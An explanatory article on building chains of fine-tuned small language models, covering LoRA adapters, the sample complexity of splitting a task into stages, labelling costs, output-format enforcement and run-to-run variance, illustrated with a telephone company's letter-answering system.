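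Specialists can share a base model because LoRA doesn't change its weights. *Orion* (2026), a system for running models on the AI processor in Apple's devices, compiles those weights into the program once and takes each adapter's small matrices as inputs, so it can switch specialists without recompiling.

Compression slightly reduces a model's quality, so Apple first trains a general-purpose adapter to recover the loss. It then trains a copy of this adapter for each feature's task. Apple said in 2024 that the design could specialise one model for dozens of tasks. Its features mostly work side by side rather than in a chain, so they show that swapping adapters is practical on a phone, but not how well specialists work in sequence.

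Switching adapters between stages of a chain also repeats computation, because an ordinary adapter changes how the model processes its input from the first word. The next stage generally has to process a long conversation again, even if the previous stage has just processed it. IBM researchers developed *Activated LoRA* (2025) to make this switching more efficient.

Stages that share a base model also depend on it. An adapter corrects one particular set of weights, so Apple (2024) built a system for quickly retraining and testing its adapters whenever the base model changed. Apple also gave outside developers a toolkit for making adapters, described in the 2025 edition of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, and they had to retrain and test theirs for each new base model too. When one developer asked on Apple's developer forum for a version of the toolkit for the 2026 operating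 systems, a reply in the thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* said that Apple no longer supported adapters. Apple's own features may still use them, but the reply shows the risk of building a chain on a base model that somebody else controls.

A dependence between stages can be harder to notice. IBM's certainty adapter estimates whether an answer from Granite 3.2 is correct, and its developers warn against using it on any other model's answers. If a company replaced the answering stage with a better model, the certainty scores would have the same format but would no longer mean the same thing. The citation adapter can work on answers from any model.

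### Testing the stages, then the chain

Testing a single stage requires inputs like those the stage will receive in use and a standard that fits its job. Apple used trained graders to judge summaries on five qualities, including readability, completeness and faithfulness to the original. A summary that was poor on any one quality was rated poor overall, so a grammatical summary containing an invented fact was still rated poor.

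IBM tested its rewriting adapter by measuring its effect on search results. For 260 questions that made sense only in context, the adapter raised the share of relevant passages found in the top 20 results from 44% to 66%, the same as rewrites by people. It was supposed to leave questions that already stood alone unchanged, but the share for those also rose, from 79% to 83%, so it must have rewritten some of them. A developer who measured only search results would not notice this error.

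Testing an adapter separately can give very misleading results, as the answerability adapter shows. On one benchmark of conversations, it caught 89% of the unanswerable questions. When Danilevsky and colleagues used a subset of the same benchmark but supplied five passages from an actual search, the system caught only 37%, compared with 8% for the base model alone. They don't explain the drop, and the two tests differ in more than one way. One possible reason is that a search returns passages on the right subject even when they lack the answer, which makes it harder to judge whether a question is answerable.

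The test compared four versions of the chain, each scored out of 100. The combined score gives full marks for declining an unanswerable question. For an answerable question, it gives marks according to how well the passages support the answer, and no marks if the system declines.

| Adapters in use | Unanswerable questions (F1) | Answerable questions (F1) | Faithfulness to the passages | Combined score |
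|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 76 | 75 | 50 |
| Rewriting | 12 | 82 | 78 | 57 |
| Answerability | 47 | 77 | 70 | 57 |
| Both | 42 | 82 | 73 | 61 |

Each adapter alone raised the combined score by seven points, but together they raised it by eleven. Rewriting also made the system worse at recognising unanswerable questions, although it only changed the passages that the answerability adapter received. A developer who looked only at the faithfulness score would have removed the answerability adapter, because that score falls when the system declines questions it could have answered. The right design therefore depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with an unnecessary refusal, which the developer has to decide before the test.

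Testing gets harder as the chain grows. Five optional adapters allow 32 combinations, of which Danilevsky and colleagues evaluated four. They also warn that results can seem to conflict, such as a high certainty score for an answer that the passages don't support. Both results can be right, since the model may know the answer from its earlier training, but somebody has to decide how the system should handle such cases.

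They also point out that a developer could add the same examples to the base model's training data. They didn't test this, so it isn't clear whether keeping the specialists separate helped.

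## Does splitting a task reduce the examples needed?

Splitting a task can greatly reduce the training examples needed, but only if the parts are much simpler than the whole and mostly independent of each other. Much of the theory that seems to support splitting is about showing a model the correct intermediate steps, and a single model can learn from those too. Somebody also has to label the steps, which can take more work than producing the examples saved.

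### Counting the combinations

A general rule explains why the telephone company needs 60 examples to cover every combination of kind, product and tone, but only 12 to cover each factor separately. If the right reply depends on *a* possible contexts (such as the customer's mood), *b* contents and *c* wordings, covering every combination takes at least *a* × *b* × *c* examples, while covering each factor separately takes *a* + *b* + *c*. With 10 contexts, 20 contents and 15 wordings, the totals are 3,000 and 45. A fourth factor with ten values would raise them to 30,000 and 55.

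The smaller figure, 45, is right only if the factors are independent. If the right tone depends on the content as well as the context, the model that sets the tone has to learn 200 pairs of content and context, and the total rises to 235. If a stage's output depends on all three factors together, that stage needs the full 3,000.

Real tasks probably fall in between, with a general rule and some exceptions. Suppose 10 of the 200 pairs of context and content call for an unusual tone. A company that knew which ten could cover them with ten extra examples. Otherwise, it would have to find them. If all the pairs are equally common, 55 letters chosen at random would include only two or three of the ten on average. Splitting doesn't help with this search, because somebody has to look at context and content together.

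The larger figure is also questionable, because it assumes that a single model can't handle a combination it hasn't seen. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied tasks made up of T operations in a row, each chosen from D possibilities, which gives D^T tasks in all. They proved that a learner can in principle learn all of them after training on a number of tasks roughly proportional to D. With ten possible operations and five steps, a modest multiple of ten training tasks could be enough for all 100,000. They also trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and found that they generalised this way in logical puzzles, arithmetic and translation. So a single model can also manage with a number closer to the sum than the product.

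A model still needs to have seen the parts during training. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) describes training models on a random sample of pairs of operations and testing them on two sets of new pairs. In one set, both operations had appeared in other training pairs, while in the other, at least one had never appeared. Only pairs with two familiar parts can fall within the paper's "coverage", and even some of those may fall outside it. The telephone company's single dataset may therefore not need a letter for every combination of product and complaint, but it does need to include every product and every complaint, preferably in several combinations.

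### Failures that multiply and failures that add

Learning theory replaces this counting with a more general measure. The sample complexity of a task is the number of training examples needed to reach a stated error rate with stated confidence. It depends on how many different rules the learner has to choose between, which theorists often measure by the VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs on which the available rules can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For a table with 3,000 independent yes-or-no entries, d is 3,000. The number of examples needed is then roughly proportional to

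(d + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the acceptable error rate and 1 − δ is the required confidence. Halving the acceptable error rate doubles the number of examples.

The most dramatic claim for splitting comes from research on self-driving cars. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, compared a single system trained end to end with one built from meaningful parts, such as a vehicle detector. They worked at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, and were interested in extremely low failure rates. Even checking that an end-to-end system fails at a rate of ε or less takes on the order of 1/ε examples, because a smaller test will probably contain no failures.

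A system in parts can avoid this if an accident requires several things to go wrong together. For example, a car may have to be in a dangerous position while both the camera and the radar miss it. Call the events z₁ to z_T, and suppose that each is at most c times as likely when the earlier ones have occurred as it is in general. Then

P(all of them occur) ≤ c^T × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T).

If three events each have a probability of one in a million and c = 1.1, the chance of all three occurring is at most about 1.3 in 10¹⁸. About 16 million examples in which none of the events occurs would establish this with 95% confidence, according to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula. Testing the whole system directly would take on the order of 10¹⁸ examples. The reduction is exponential because each extra safeguard multiplies the failure rate by another small number. But it applies to the examples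 needed to check a system, and training the parts may take more.

A serial text chain rarely has this structure. If the classifier mistakes a complaint for an enquiry, the reply may be wrong even if the later stages work perfectly, and there is no radar to catch what the camera missed. The bound that fits is the one that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give for their full system. If g₁ to g_k are failures of the k parts, and all the parts work together at least half the time, then

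P(system fails) ≤ 2 × [P(g₁) + … + P(g_k)] + P(system fails, given that no part fails).

The factor of 2 comes from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's method of proof, and adding the probabilities gives the same bound without it. If each of the telephone company's three stages fails on 2% of letters, stage failures can spoil the replies to at most 6% of letters. The last term adds the letters for which every stage does its subtask correctly but the reply is still bad. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare this kind of failure to a tyre exploding and assume that its probability is close to zero. In a text chain it may well be the largest term, because it includes every letter with important details that the form had no place for.

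Splitting a task also raises the number of examples each stage needs, because the stages' failures add up. To keep the total failure rate of three stages at ε, each stage has to reach ε/3, which takes about three times as many examples as reaching ε. In the earlier illustration, the 45 examples become 135, still far fewer than the 3,000 needed for the whole task. But if the split had only divided the difficulty evenly, into three stages with a d of 1,000 each, each stage would need 3,000 examples, and the chain would need 9,000 stage examples where the whole task needed 3,000. By this worst-case calculation, splitting into three saves examples only if the whole task is more than three times as complex as the parts combined. A chain may do better in practice, since later stages sometimes recover from earlier mistakes.

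### When the steps make a task learnable

For some tasks, extra examples of the whole task barely help a model learn, but examples of the steps help a great deal. The standard example is parity, in which the model sees a string of 32 zeros and ones and must say whether 16 hidden positions contain an odd or even number of ones.

There are about 601 million possible sets of 16 positions, and forty random examples would almost certainly be enough data to rule out all the wrong ones. The task is still difficult because a wrong set gives the right answer exactly half the time, even if it differs from the hidden set by a single swap. Neural networks learn by making many small adjustments in the direction that reduces the error. Here, a nearly right set has the same error as a completely wrong one, so the network can't use the error to tell which direction is better.

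Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, added labels for the steps. The first eight labels each give the parity of two of the hidden positions. The next four combine those results in pairs, the next two combine them again, and the last is the answer. Each of the first steps is easy to learn because there are only 496 pairs of positions. Each later step depends on only two earlier results. Wies and colleagues proved that a simple neural network can learn parity this way, and that the number of examples and training steps it needs grows only polynomially (as a fixed power) with the length of the string.

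They extended the result to any task that divides into a polynomial number of simple steps, each depending on a fixed number of earlier ones. For some of these tasks, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm trained only on final answers can do even slightly better than guessing. The same tasks become learnable when the training examples also label the intermediate steps.

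The theorem is about one network that reads the input, predicts each step in turn and then predicts the answer. During training it receives the correct earlier steps, and afterwards it uses its own predictions. Wies and colleagues show that its final error rate is at most the sum of its error rates on the steps, as in the driving example. They also cite an experiment on eight-digit addition by Nye and colleagues (2022), in which a language model trained with intermediate calculations got more than 99% right, compared with about 35% without them.

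Much of this may not apply to answering letters. Parity is hard because partial knowledge doesn't help, but a model that half understands a complaint can usually write a better reply than one that doesn't understand it. Drafting may also depend on many details of the letter rather than on just two earlier results. The theorem is most relevant to tasks with long calculations or strict logic, where a single error changes the answer.

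### More steps, more examples?

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies how the number of examples needed depends on the number of steps, T. The learner must find a rule that reads a string and adds one symbol. Applying the rule T times produces T symbols, the last of which is the answer. If the training examples show only the final answers, the number needed can grow in proportion to d × T, where d measures the complexity of the set of possible rules. If they show every step, the paper proves that a number proportional to d × log T is enough.

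*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) removed the remaining dependence on T. When the examples show every step, the same upper limit on the number of examples needed applies for any number of steps, as long as the one-step rule has a finite VC dimension. That limit can be large because the proof includes a factor that can grow exponentially with d, although for simple linear rules the factor grows only in proportion to d.

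Hanneke and colleagues proved that when examples leave out the intermediate steps, the number of examples needed can grow with the number of steps at almost any rate from constant to linear. Their examples use a hidden sequence of zeros and ones. If the input matches the start of the sequence, the rule adds the next symbol, and otherwise it adds a zero. Learning one step has a VC dimension of 1. Learning the symbol T steps ahead has a VC dimension of T, because T places in the sequence can each hold either symbol. The growth slows if only certain places can hold ones. If those places are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, counted from some starting point, then 1,024 steps give a VC dimension of 11 instead of 1,024. A developer therefore can't tell from a task's number of steps how many whole examples it needs.

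Neither result supports training separate models. Both rely on applying the same rule at every step, as a single language model does when it writes out its reasoning. A worked example with T steps then provides T examples of that rule, but if each step has its own model, each model gets only one. Joshi and colleagues stress that the number of worked examples needed must then grow linearly with T, even when every step is shown.

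| What the training data shows | One model for every step | A different model for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Anything from no growth to linear growth | Linear growth in the worst case, or slightly faster |
| Every step | No growth | Linear growth in the worst case |

For a chain of three stages, this disadvantage is at most about a factor of three, and a stage that only classifies letters may be easier to learn than a rule that does everything. So separate models could still reduce the examples needed, although in the theory the main benefit comes from the labelled steps. The theory also leaves out the most important fact about fine-tuning, that the model has already learned a great deal from general text.

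A whole task can even be easier to learn than its parts. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, for one family of rules, a task with an even number of steps needs no training examples, while a task with an odd number of steps, even just one, is impossible to learn. Similarly, if a company sends every customer the same acknowledgement, a model could learn the task from one letter, but it would need a large dataset if it first had to sort the letters into 50 types. The mathematical result depends on rules of unlimited complexity, so it isn't typical, but it warns developers against assuming that a smaller piece of a task needs less data.

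### How many examples real tasks take

Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured this directly for 30 fairly narrow tasks, mostly classification and question answering. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on seven training sets for each task, ranging from 50 to 5,000 examples. The model improved on some tasks with only 50 examples, but on others it hardly improved until the training set passed a certain size, and then improved sharply.

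The table shows six of the tasks. The last column gives the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved, averaged over training sizes on a logarithmic scale. A score near 1 means that a few examples were enough.

| Task | Accuracy before | Best accuracy after | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting indirect answers to questions | 11% | 91% | 0.67 |
| Spotting reports of harmful drug reactions | 47% | 95% | 0.66 |
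| Sorting bank customers' queries into 77 types | 33% | 93% | 0.43 |
| Tracking objects that people swap | 20% | 95% | 0.26 |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two texts | 62% | 86% | 0.19 |
| Answering yes-or-no questions about a passage | 85% | 90% | 0.17 |

Judging whether a word keeps its meaning is about as narrow as a subtask can be, yet it was one of the slowest to learn. Sorting bank queries, the task closest to the telephone company's first stage, ranked near the middle for learning speed. The model's accuracy before fine-tuning did not reliably predict how much data a task would need.

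Averaged over all the tasks, fine-tuning on 50 examples raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points, 500 by 32, and 5,000 by 41. Je and Raffel label these figures average accuracy, but the figures match the gains over the model before fine-tuning. Some of the early gain probably came from learning to phrase the answer correctly, since the test accepted only exact matches. On one test of whether a statement follows from a text, the model scored 26% before fine-tuning, worse than guessing. Fifty examples may be enough to correct how a model phrases its answers but too few to teach it anything harder. Helland and colleagues' experiment used datasets of 10 and 40 examples, smaller than any that Je and Raffel tried.

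Je and Raffel also mostly looked for tasks that a model could nearly master within 5,000 examples, which favours small datasets. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, the model remained below about 75% of human performance even with 10,000 examples. None of the tasks came from splitting a larger one, so the study can't show whether splitting saves data. It does show that a chain could easily contain one stage that needs 50 examples and another that needs thousands. Splitting would then isolate the hard part without making it easier.

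Je and Raffel also offer a way to predict which stages will need many examples. They take 32 labelled examples on which the model is least confident and calculate how each one would change the model's weights. If the changes point in similar directions, the model will probably need less data than if they conflict. Across the 30 tasks, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.675 with actual data efficiency (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). To reach 70% of the possible improvement, developers who followed its estimates would label 219 more examples than necessary on average, compared with 3,860 if they always labelled 5,000. The advantage was smaller for a target of 95%, with 1,115 unnecessary examples against 1,699. The method could be especially useful for a chain, since a developer could test a proposed split with a few dozen labels per stage.

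### An equal-data comparison from 2022

In *Learning to Perform Complex Tasks through Compositional Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Bursztyn, Demeter and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing whether examples of the parts of a task are more useful than examples of the whole task. They fine-tuned Curie, a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, to make simple recommendations. For instance, given a customer who dislikes cold weather and a choice between London and Lisbon, it should recommend Lisbon.

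They divided the task into knowing the facts (Lisbon's average temperature), comparing two places (Lisbon is warmer) and making the recommendation. One version of the model trained on the facts and recommendations. The other trained on the facts, comparisons and about half as many recommendations, so that both had almost exactly the same amount of text. The test used places that had appeared in the facts but never in a training comparison or recommendation.

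For cities, the version with comparisons was right 95% of the time, against 93% for the version without. For restaurants in Toronto, the scores were 74% and 56%, where guessing would score 50%. Bursztyn and colleagues made up the restaurants' distances, so the model could not have learned them in its earlier training. Doubling the number of recommendations without adding comparisons raised the score by only one point in each case. So when the model lacked background knowledge, examples of the missing step helped far more than extra examples of the whole task.

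A very small set of examples could also help if it addressed the right weakness. In another experiment, the researchers left out all recommendations based on one attribute, such as distance, and the model then made many mistakes with preferences phrased as dislikes. Adding 12 statements that translated dislikes into likes raised the restaurant score from 56% to 65% in one case and from 67% to 69% in the other.

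These results come from an old model on an artificial task, and the full training sets contained thousands of examples. The same model learned all the parts and gave its recommendation directly, without writing out the steps. The experiment therefore provides good evidence for training on the parts of a task but no evidence for giving each part its own model.

### What the labels cost

Bursztyn and colleagues could produce comparisons for almost nothing, because a program can work out which of two cities is warmer from a table of temperatures. The telephone company has no such table for its letters. Splitting saves it money only if

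n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + n₃c₃ < n × c,

where n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of examples for the three stages, c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs of labelling each one, and n and c are the same quantities for the whole task.

Suppose a clerk needs 15 seconds to label a letter's type, two minutes to fill in the extraction form and ten minutes to write a good reply. If the single model needs 600 letters with new replies, the clerk will spend 100 hours writing the replies. If each stage of the chain needs only 200 examples, the total is about 41 hours, so splitting saves more than half the work. But if the company already has an archive of letters with good replies, the single model's 600 examples take almost no work. The drafting stage can use the archive too, but the clerk still has to spend seven and a half hours on labels and forms for the other two stages, so the chain takes more work even though it needs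 only a third as many letters.

The stages also need labelled examples for testing. To show with 95% confidence that a stage fails on fewer than 2% of letters, the company needs the stage to handle 149 test letters without a mistake. Three stages therefore need 447 labels, in addition to a test of the whole chain. Handling forty letters without a mistake would show only that a stage's failure rate is below about 7%.

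The difference between counting examples and counting labels matters more for longer procedures. Hanneke and colleagues' limit on the number of examples doesn't grow with the number of steps, but each example needs a label for every step. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted labels instead. They studied machines that update a state by the same rule at every step, as in keeping a running total. Learning from labels on every step takes a number of labels at least proportional to d × T, and learning from final answers alone takes just as many in the worst case.

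Rajaraman and colleagues avoid most of this labelling by letting the learner choose which steps to have labelled. Their algorithm trains models on short stretches of the procedure, concentrates on the stretches that earlier models got wrong, and joins the improved models together to cover longer ones. The number of labels then grows more slowly than any fixed power of T. The method depends on every stretch being a shorter version of the same task, which is true of a running total but not of a chain that classifies a letter and then drafts a reply. It also treats labelling a late step as no more work than labelling an early one. They acknowledge that this may seem artificial, since finding the state at step 500 can mean working through the previous 499.

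A large model can supply labels much more cheaply than a clerk, but the models trained on them may learn its consistent mistakes. Either way, the labels depend on the interface. If the company adds a field to the form for a death in the family after training, somebody has to recheck the 200 letters used to train the extraction stage, and the drafting stage needs new examples that use the field. It makes sense to try the form on a few dozen letters before paying to label the rest. The company can still decide against a chain at that point, because the same labels could train one model on all the subtasks.

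## Does a small dataset make a model more predictable on its own subtask?

A small dataset is easier to read, but it doesn't make the trained model's behaviour more consistent, and it determines less of that behaviour. The idea that small datasets give predictable models combines three claims: a person can read and audit all the examples, a narrow range of outputs leaves fewer ways to go wrong, and less data makes behaviour more consistent. These claims need separate tests, because a developer could read every example and still get a model that behaves differently each time it is trained.

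### What reading the examples can reveal

Wrong labels are the first thing to look for when reading a dataset. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes one set of experiments in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on data they had damaged in several ways. Only wrong labels substantially lowered its accuracy. Accuracy was 82.3% with 40% of the labels flipped at random, and 75.5% when the researchers chose which labels to flip by their influence on the model. Someone who notices a wrong label can't easily see how much influence it has.

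A program can find other faults, such as blank prompts and duplicates, about as easily in 30,000 rows as in forty. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) audited a public dataset of prompts labelled safe or unsafe before using it to fine-tune small classifiers. Of its 30,007 training rows, 911 had their prompts blanked out. The test set shared 219 of its 1,964 prompts with the training set, and 34 of those were labelled differently in the two sets.

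Careful work on a large dataset can also improve a model even when nobody reads all of the data. In *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale*, Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales (2026) fine-tuned small models to mark correct and incorrect grammar in language learners' sentences. They reviewed 100,000 records with a large general model, rules and automatic checks, and added about 90,000 synthetic examples. The resulting models found 37 to 41 percentage points more of the correct annotations than the same models trained on unreviewed data. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the review from that of the synthetic examples.

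Omissions from a dataset are harder to notice. In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models to turn spoken pizza orders into structured records, and to refuse anything that wasn't purely an order. A program generated the training orders, and none of them included greetings, thanks or stories about the party the pizzas were for. The trained models refused between 2.1% and 10.1% of genuine orders written by people, depending on the model and output format.

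Someone who had read the training data might have expected trouble with polite customers, but couldn't have predicted which of their orders the model would refuse. Nearly all the refused orders contained a word that never appeared in the training orders, but so did 81% of the orders that the larger model answered. For a version that refuses 3.4% of orders, predicting a refusal whenever an order contained an unfamiliar word would therefore be wrong about 96% of the time.

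### Fewer possible outputs

If the telephone company's classifier can output only five labels, it can't promise a refund or insult a customer, but it can still choose the wrong label. A narrow range of outputs limits the kinds of mistake a model can make but doesn't determine how often it makes them.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* applies this idea to format. A program that reads a model's output needs it in one format, such as JSON. A general model has learned many formats and may occasionally use one the program can't read. Belcak and colleagues argue that a small model trained on a single format is preferable because it doesn't need to handle the others, but they don't test this.

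*How Small Can You Go?* (Huang, Drietomský and colleagues, 2026) tests this fairly directly. Eight models extracted ten fields, such as the merchant's name and city, from descriptions of card payments. Each model ran with two prompts, both with and without fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the share of outputs in the required format ranged from 0% to 100%. After fine-tuning with LoRA on 6,125 examples, it was at least 95.6% for every combination of model and prompt.

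Some of the earlier failures could be fixed without fine-tuning, by spelling out the required format in the prompt. Only one of the two prompts did this, and with it four of the eight models complied at least 97% of the time before any fine-tuning. One of those four, with 0.8 billion parameters, produced the right format every time but had an F1 score of only 2.5 out of 100 for the contents. Fine-tuning raised that score to 94.6. Format and content can improve separately, so a developer has to measure both.

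Training on one format doesn't guarantee that a model will keep to it. Celikik and colleagues trained two small models from successive generations with the same recipe. The newer model produced unreadable output on 0.03% of test sentences, and the older one on 57.4%. The older model's loss on held-out data had fallen smoothly during training, so a developer who watched only that figure would have missed the problem.

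The choice of output format can matter as much as using a single format. Ahmed and colleagues wrote the same pizza orders in six formats that carried identical information. One used ordinary words, as in "pizza 1 extra cheese pepperoni", and another used a terse code, as in "p 1 +cheese pepperoni". The larger model got 87.5% of orders exactly right with the words and 79.7% with the code, so shortening the output didn't help by itself.

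The dataset's original bracketed format was nearly as accurate as the word format, at 85.8%, but its mistakes were harder to catch. It produced a valid but wrong order 10.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for the word format. Much of the difference came from negation, since the word format let the model write "no onions" as the customer had said it. The word format also produced more outputs that no program could read, 4.6% against 0.6%, but a program can reject those and ask the customer again.

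### What constrained decoding guarantees

A developer can also enforce a format without training. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that it could write next. In constrained decoding, a program removes the tokens that would break the format, and the model chooses among the rest. If p(t) is the model's original probability for an allowed token t, its new probability is

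p(t) / Σ p(u),

where the sum covers all the allowed tokens u. If the program lets the output finish, the result must follow the format.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested constrained decoding on five prompted models with 14 tasks. Between 78.6% and 100% of outputs were valid without it, and all were valid with it. It also corrected some contents, such as prices written as text where the format required numbers. But one task needed both a web search and an email, and the smallest model requested only the search. The format allowed a single request, so the output was valid but incomplete. A larger model requested both, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

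Enforcing a format can even make the contents worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked a prompted model with 1.5 billion parameters to fill in calendar entries. Every entry was valid whether the prompt only described the format or constrained decoding enforced it, but enforcing it cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48%. Almost all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a meeting that should have lasted 30. However, on a separate set of reasoning tasks, one of Ray's three main models became more accurate under the constraint.

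Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) describe how this can happen in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*. Suppose a model gives a 98% probability to starting a sentence that works out the answer, but the format requires a digit. The program must then choose a digit from the remaining 2%, which may be a poor guide to the right answer. They instead let the model write a draft freely and applied the format afterwards. For a prompted model with a billion parameters, this raised the share of school mathematics problems with a correct and valid answer from 15.2% to 39.0%.

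A model fine-tuned on its output format should already give valid tokens most of the probability, so constrained decoding should distort its answers less. It is therefore sensible to combine the two methods, but the experiments by Chavan, Ray and Reddy and colleagues used only prompted models. Neither method can make the telephone company's extraction stage choose the right amount when a letter mentions two.

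### The same data can produce different models

The claim that less data makes a model more predictable has the least support. Training is partly random, and a number called the random seed controls much of that randomness, including the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. Researchers can change only the seed to see how much models trained on the same data differ.

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, 2,100 times, changing only the random seed. On three datasets of 2,500 to 8,600 examples, the standard deviation of the scores was between 0.06 and 0.10, on scales where 1 is perfect. On a dataset of 67,000 examples, it was 0.003. Some runs on the small datasets did only about as well as a model that always gives the most common label. The four datasets were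 also for different tasks, so size may not explain the whole difference.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested size more directly in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*. They fine-tuned BERT on 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, using 25 seeds. With the usual three passes through the data, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. But three passes through 1,000 examples, in batches of 16, adjust the weights only about 188 times, compared with about 19,600 times for the largest full dataset. When they trained on the small sets for as many steps as on the full ones, the variation between runs fell almost to its level on the full datasets, and only one run failed.

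A small dataset doesn't have to make a model unstable. In the failed runs, the adjustments to the lower layers of the network had shrunk almost to nothing, and better training settings largely prevented this. On one task with about 2,500 examples, smaller early steps and 20 passes through the data reduced the standard deviation of accuracy from 4.5 points to 2.7 and raised average accuracy from 50.9% to 67.3%. Longer training made models trained on small datasets about as stable as those trained on large ones, but the models trained on 1,000 examples were still less accurate.

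A more recent study shows how much the effect depends on the task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from two standard collections, GLUE and SuperGLUE. They measured the spread of results across seeds and how often two models trained with different seeds gave the same answer. They call their measure of spread a variance, but its formula gives a standard deviation. The table shows six of the tasks.

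| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Same answer from two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | 94.5% | 0.16 | 96.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 85.1% | 0.24 | 94.8% |
| Whether a word keeps its meaning (WiC) | 68.4% | 2.83 | 79.1% |
| Questions with several possible answers (MultiRC) | 79.0% | 12.21 | 76.2% |
| Choosing a cause or effect (COPA) | 73.2% | 12.83 | 67.6% |
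| Whether one text follows from another (RTE, SuperGLUE version) | 69.6% | 18.22 | 71.8% |

A spread of 18 points suggests that some of the RTE runs failed altogether. Across the 13 tasks, results tended to vary less when the training set was larger, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Results on MultiRC varied greatly even though its training set is fairly large.

The last column matters because models with equal scores can behave differently. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (Du and Nguyen, 2023) gives the extreme case of two models that each get half the questions right, but opposite halves. Their accuracies have a standard deviation of zero, yet they disagree on every question that has two possible answers. Similarly, two of the telephone company's classifiers could each label 90% of letters correctly and disagree on between 0% and 20% of them.

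Disagreement between models also limits what anyone can predict from the training data alone. Two models trained on the word-meaning task disagree on 20.9% of the questions. A forecaster who has read the dataset but tested neither model has to make the same forecast for both, so whenever they disagree, the forecast is wrong for at least one. Averaged over the two models, the forecaster will be wrong at least 10.5% of the time, however carefully they read the dataset.

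### Do newer models vary less?

The pizza experiment gives a cleaner comparison, because Ahmed and colleagues kept the task the same and changed the number of training orders. They trained with LoRA on five seeds and capped training at the same number of steps for every dataset. The models' accuracy varied slightly more when they were trained on less data. With 1,000 orders, its standard deviation averaged about 3 points for both models across the six output formats. With about 2.5 million orders, it averaged 2.0 points for the larger model and 2.6 for the smaller one.

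The differences can be smaller and still mislead researchers. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 predictions. With the original seed, adding training examples seemed to improve the model steadily, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers repeated the training with three new seeds.

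Fixing the seed doesn't fully solve the problem, because computers can carry out the same calculations in a slightly different order each time. For one model in *AQLoRA* (2026), scores varied as much across three runs with the same seed as across six runs with different seeds. The standard deviations were only about a quarter of a point, so the variation matters most when a developer compares models with very similar scores.

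Such variation increases the amount of labelled data a small model needs. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (2024) reports that a specialised small model needed about 100 labelled examples on average to match a general large one. Accounting for variation between runs raised that number by 100% to 200%. A company that labels only 100 letters may therefore get a good classifier from one run and a disappointing one from the next.

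### Ten letters and three rules

Models trained on the same examples can differ because those examples don't settle what the model should do in every case. Researchers call this underspecification, and *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) lists it as one cause of variation between runs. Suppose the telephone company trains a classifier on these ten sentences.

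Complaints:

- You charged me twice in March.
- My line has been dead since Monday.
- The engineer never came.
- My bill is wrong again.
- You sent my refund to the wrong account.

Enquiries:

- How do I change my address?
- Do you offer a cheaper plan?
- When does my contract end?
- Can I keep my number if I move?
- What does roaming cost in Spain?

The company wants the model to learn that a complaint reports something that has gone wrong. But two simpler rules also fit all ten sentences. One treats anything that ends in a question mark as an enquiry and everything else as a complaint. The other looks for the words "twice", "dead", "never" and "wrong", and treats any sentence that contains one of them as a complaint. The three rules give different answers on new letters:

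| New letter | By meaning | By punctuation | By key words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did you charge me twice? | Complaint | Enquiry | Complaint |
| Please tell me when my contract ends. | Enquiry | Complaint | Enquiry |
| The new router keeps overheating. | Complaint | Complaint | Enquiry |

Ten examples leave room for many more rules than these. A rule that matches each label only by chance has a 1 in 2¹⁰ (1 in 1,024) chance of matching all ten, so about 977 out of a million such rules would fit. Another ten examples would leave only about one if they were varied. Ten more questions and ten more statements of the same kind would not rule out the punctuation rule, which would also get a perfect score on a test set of similar letters.

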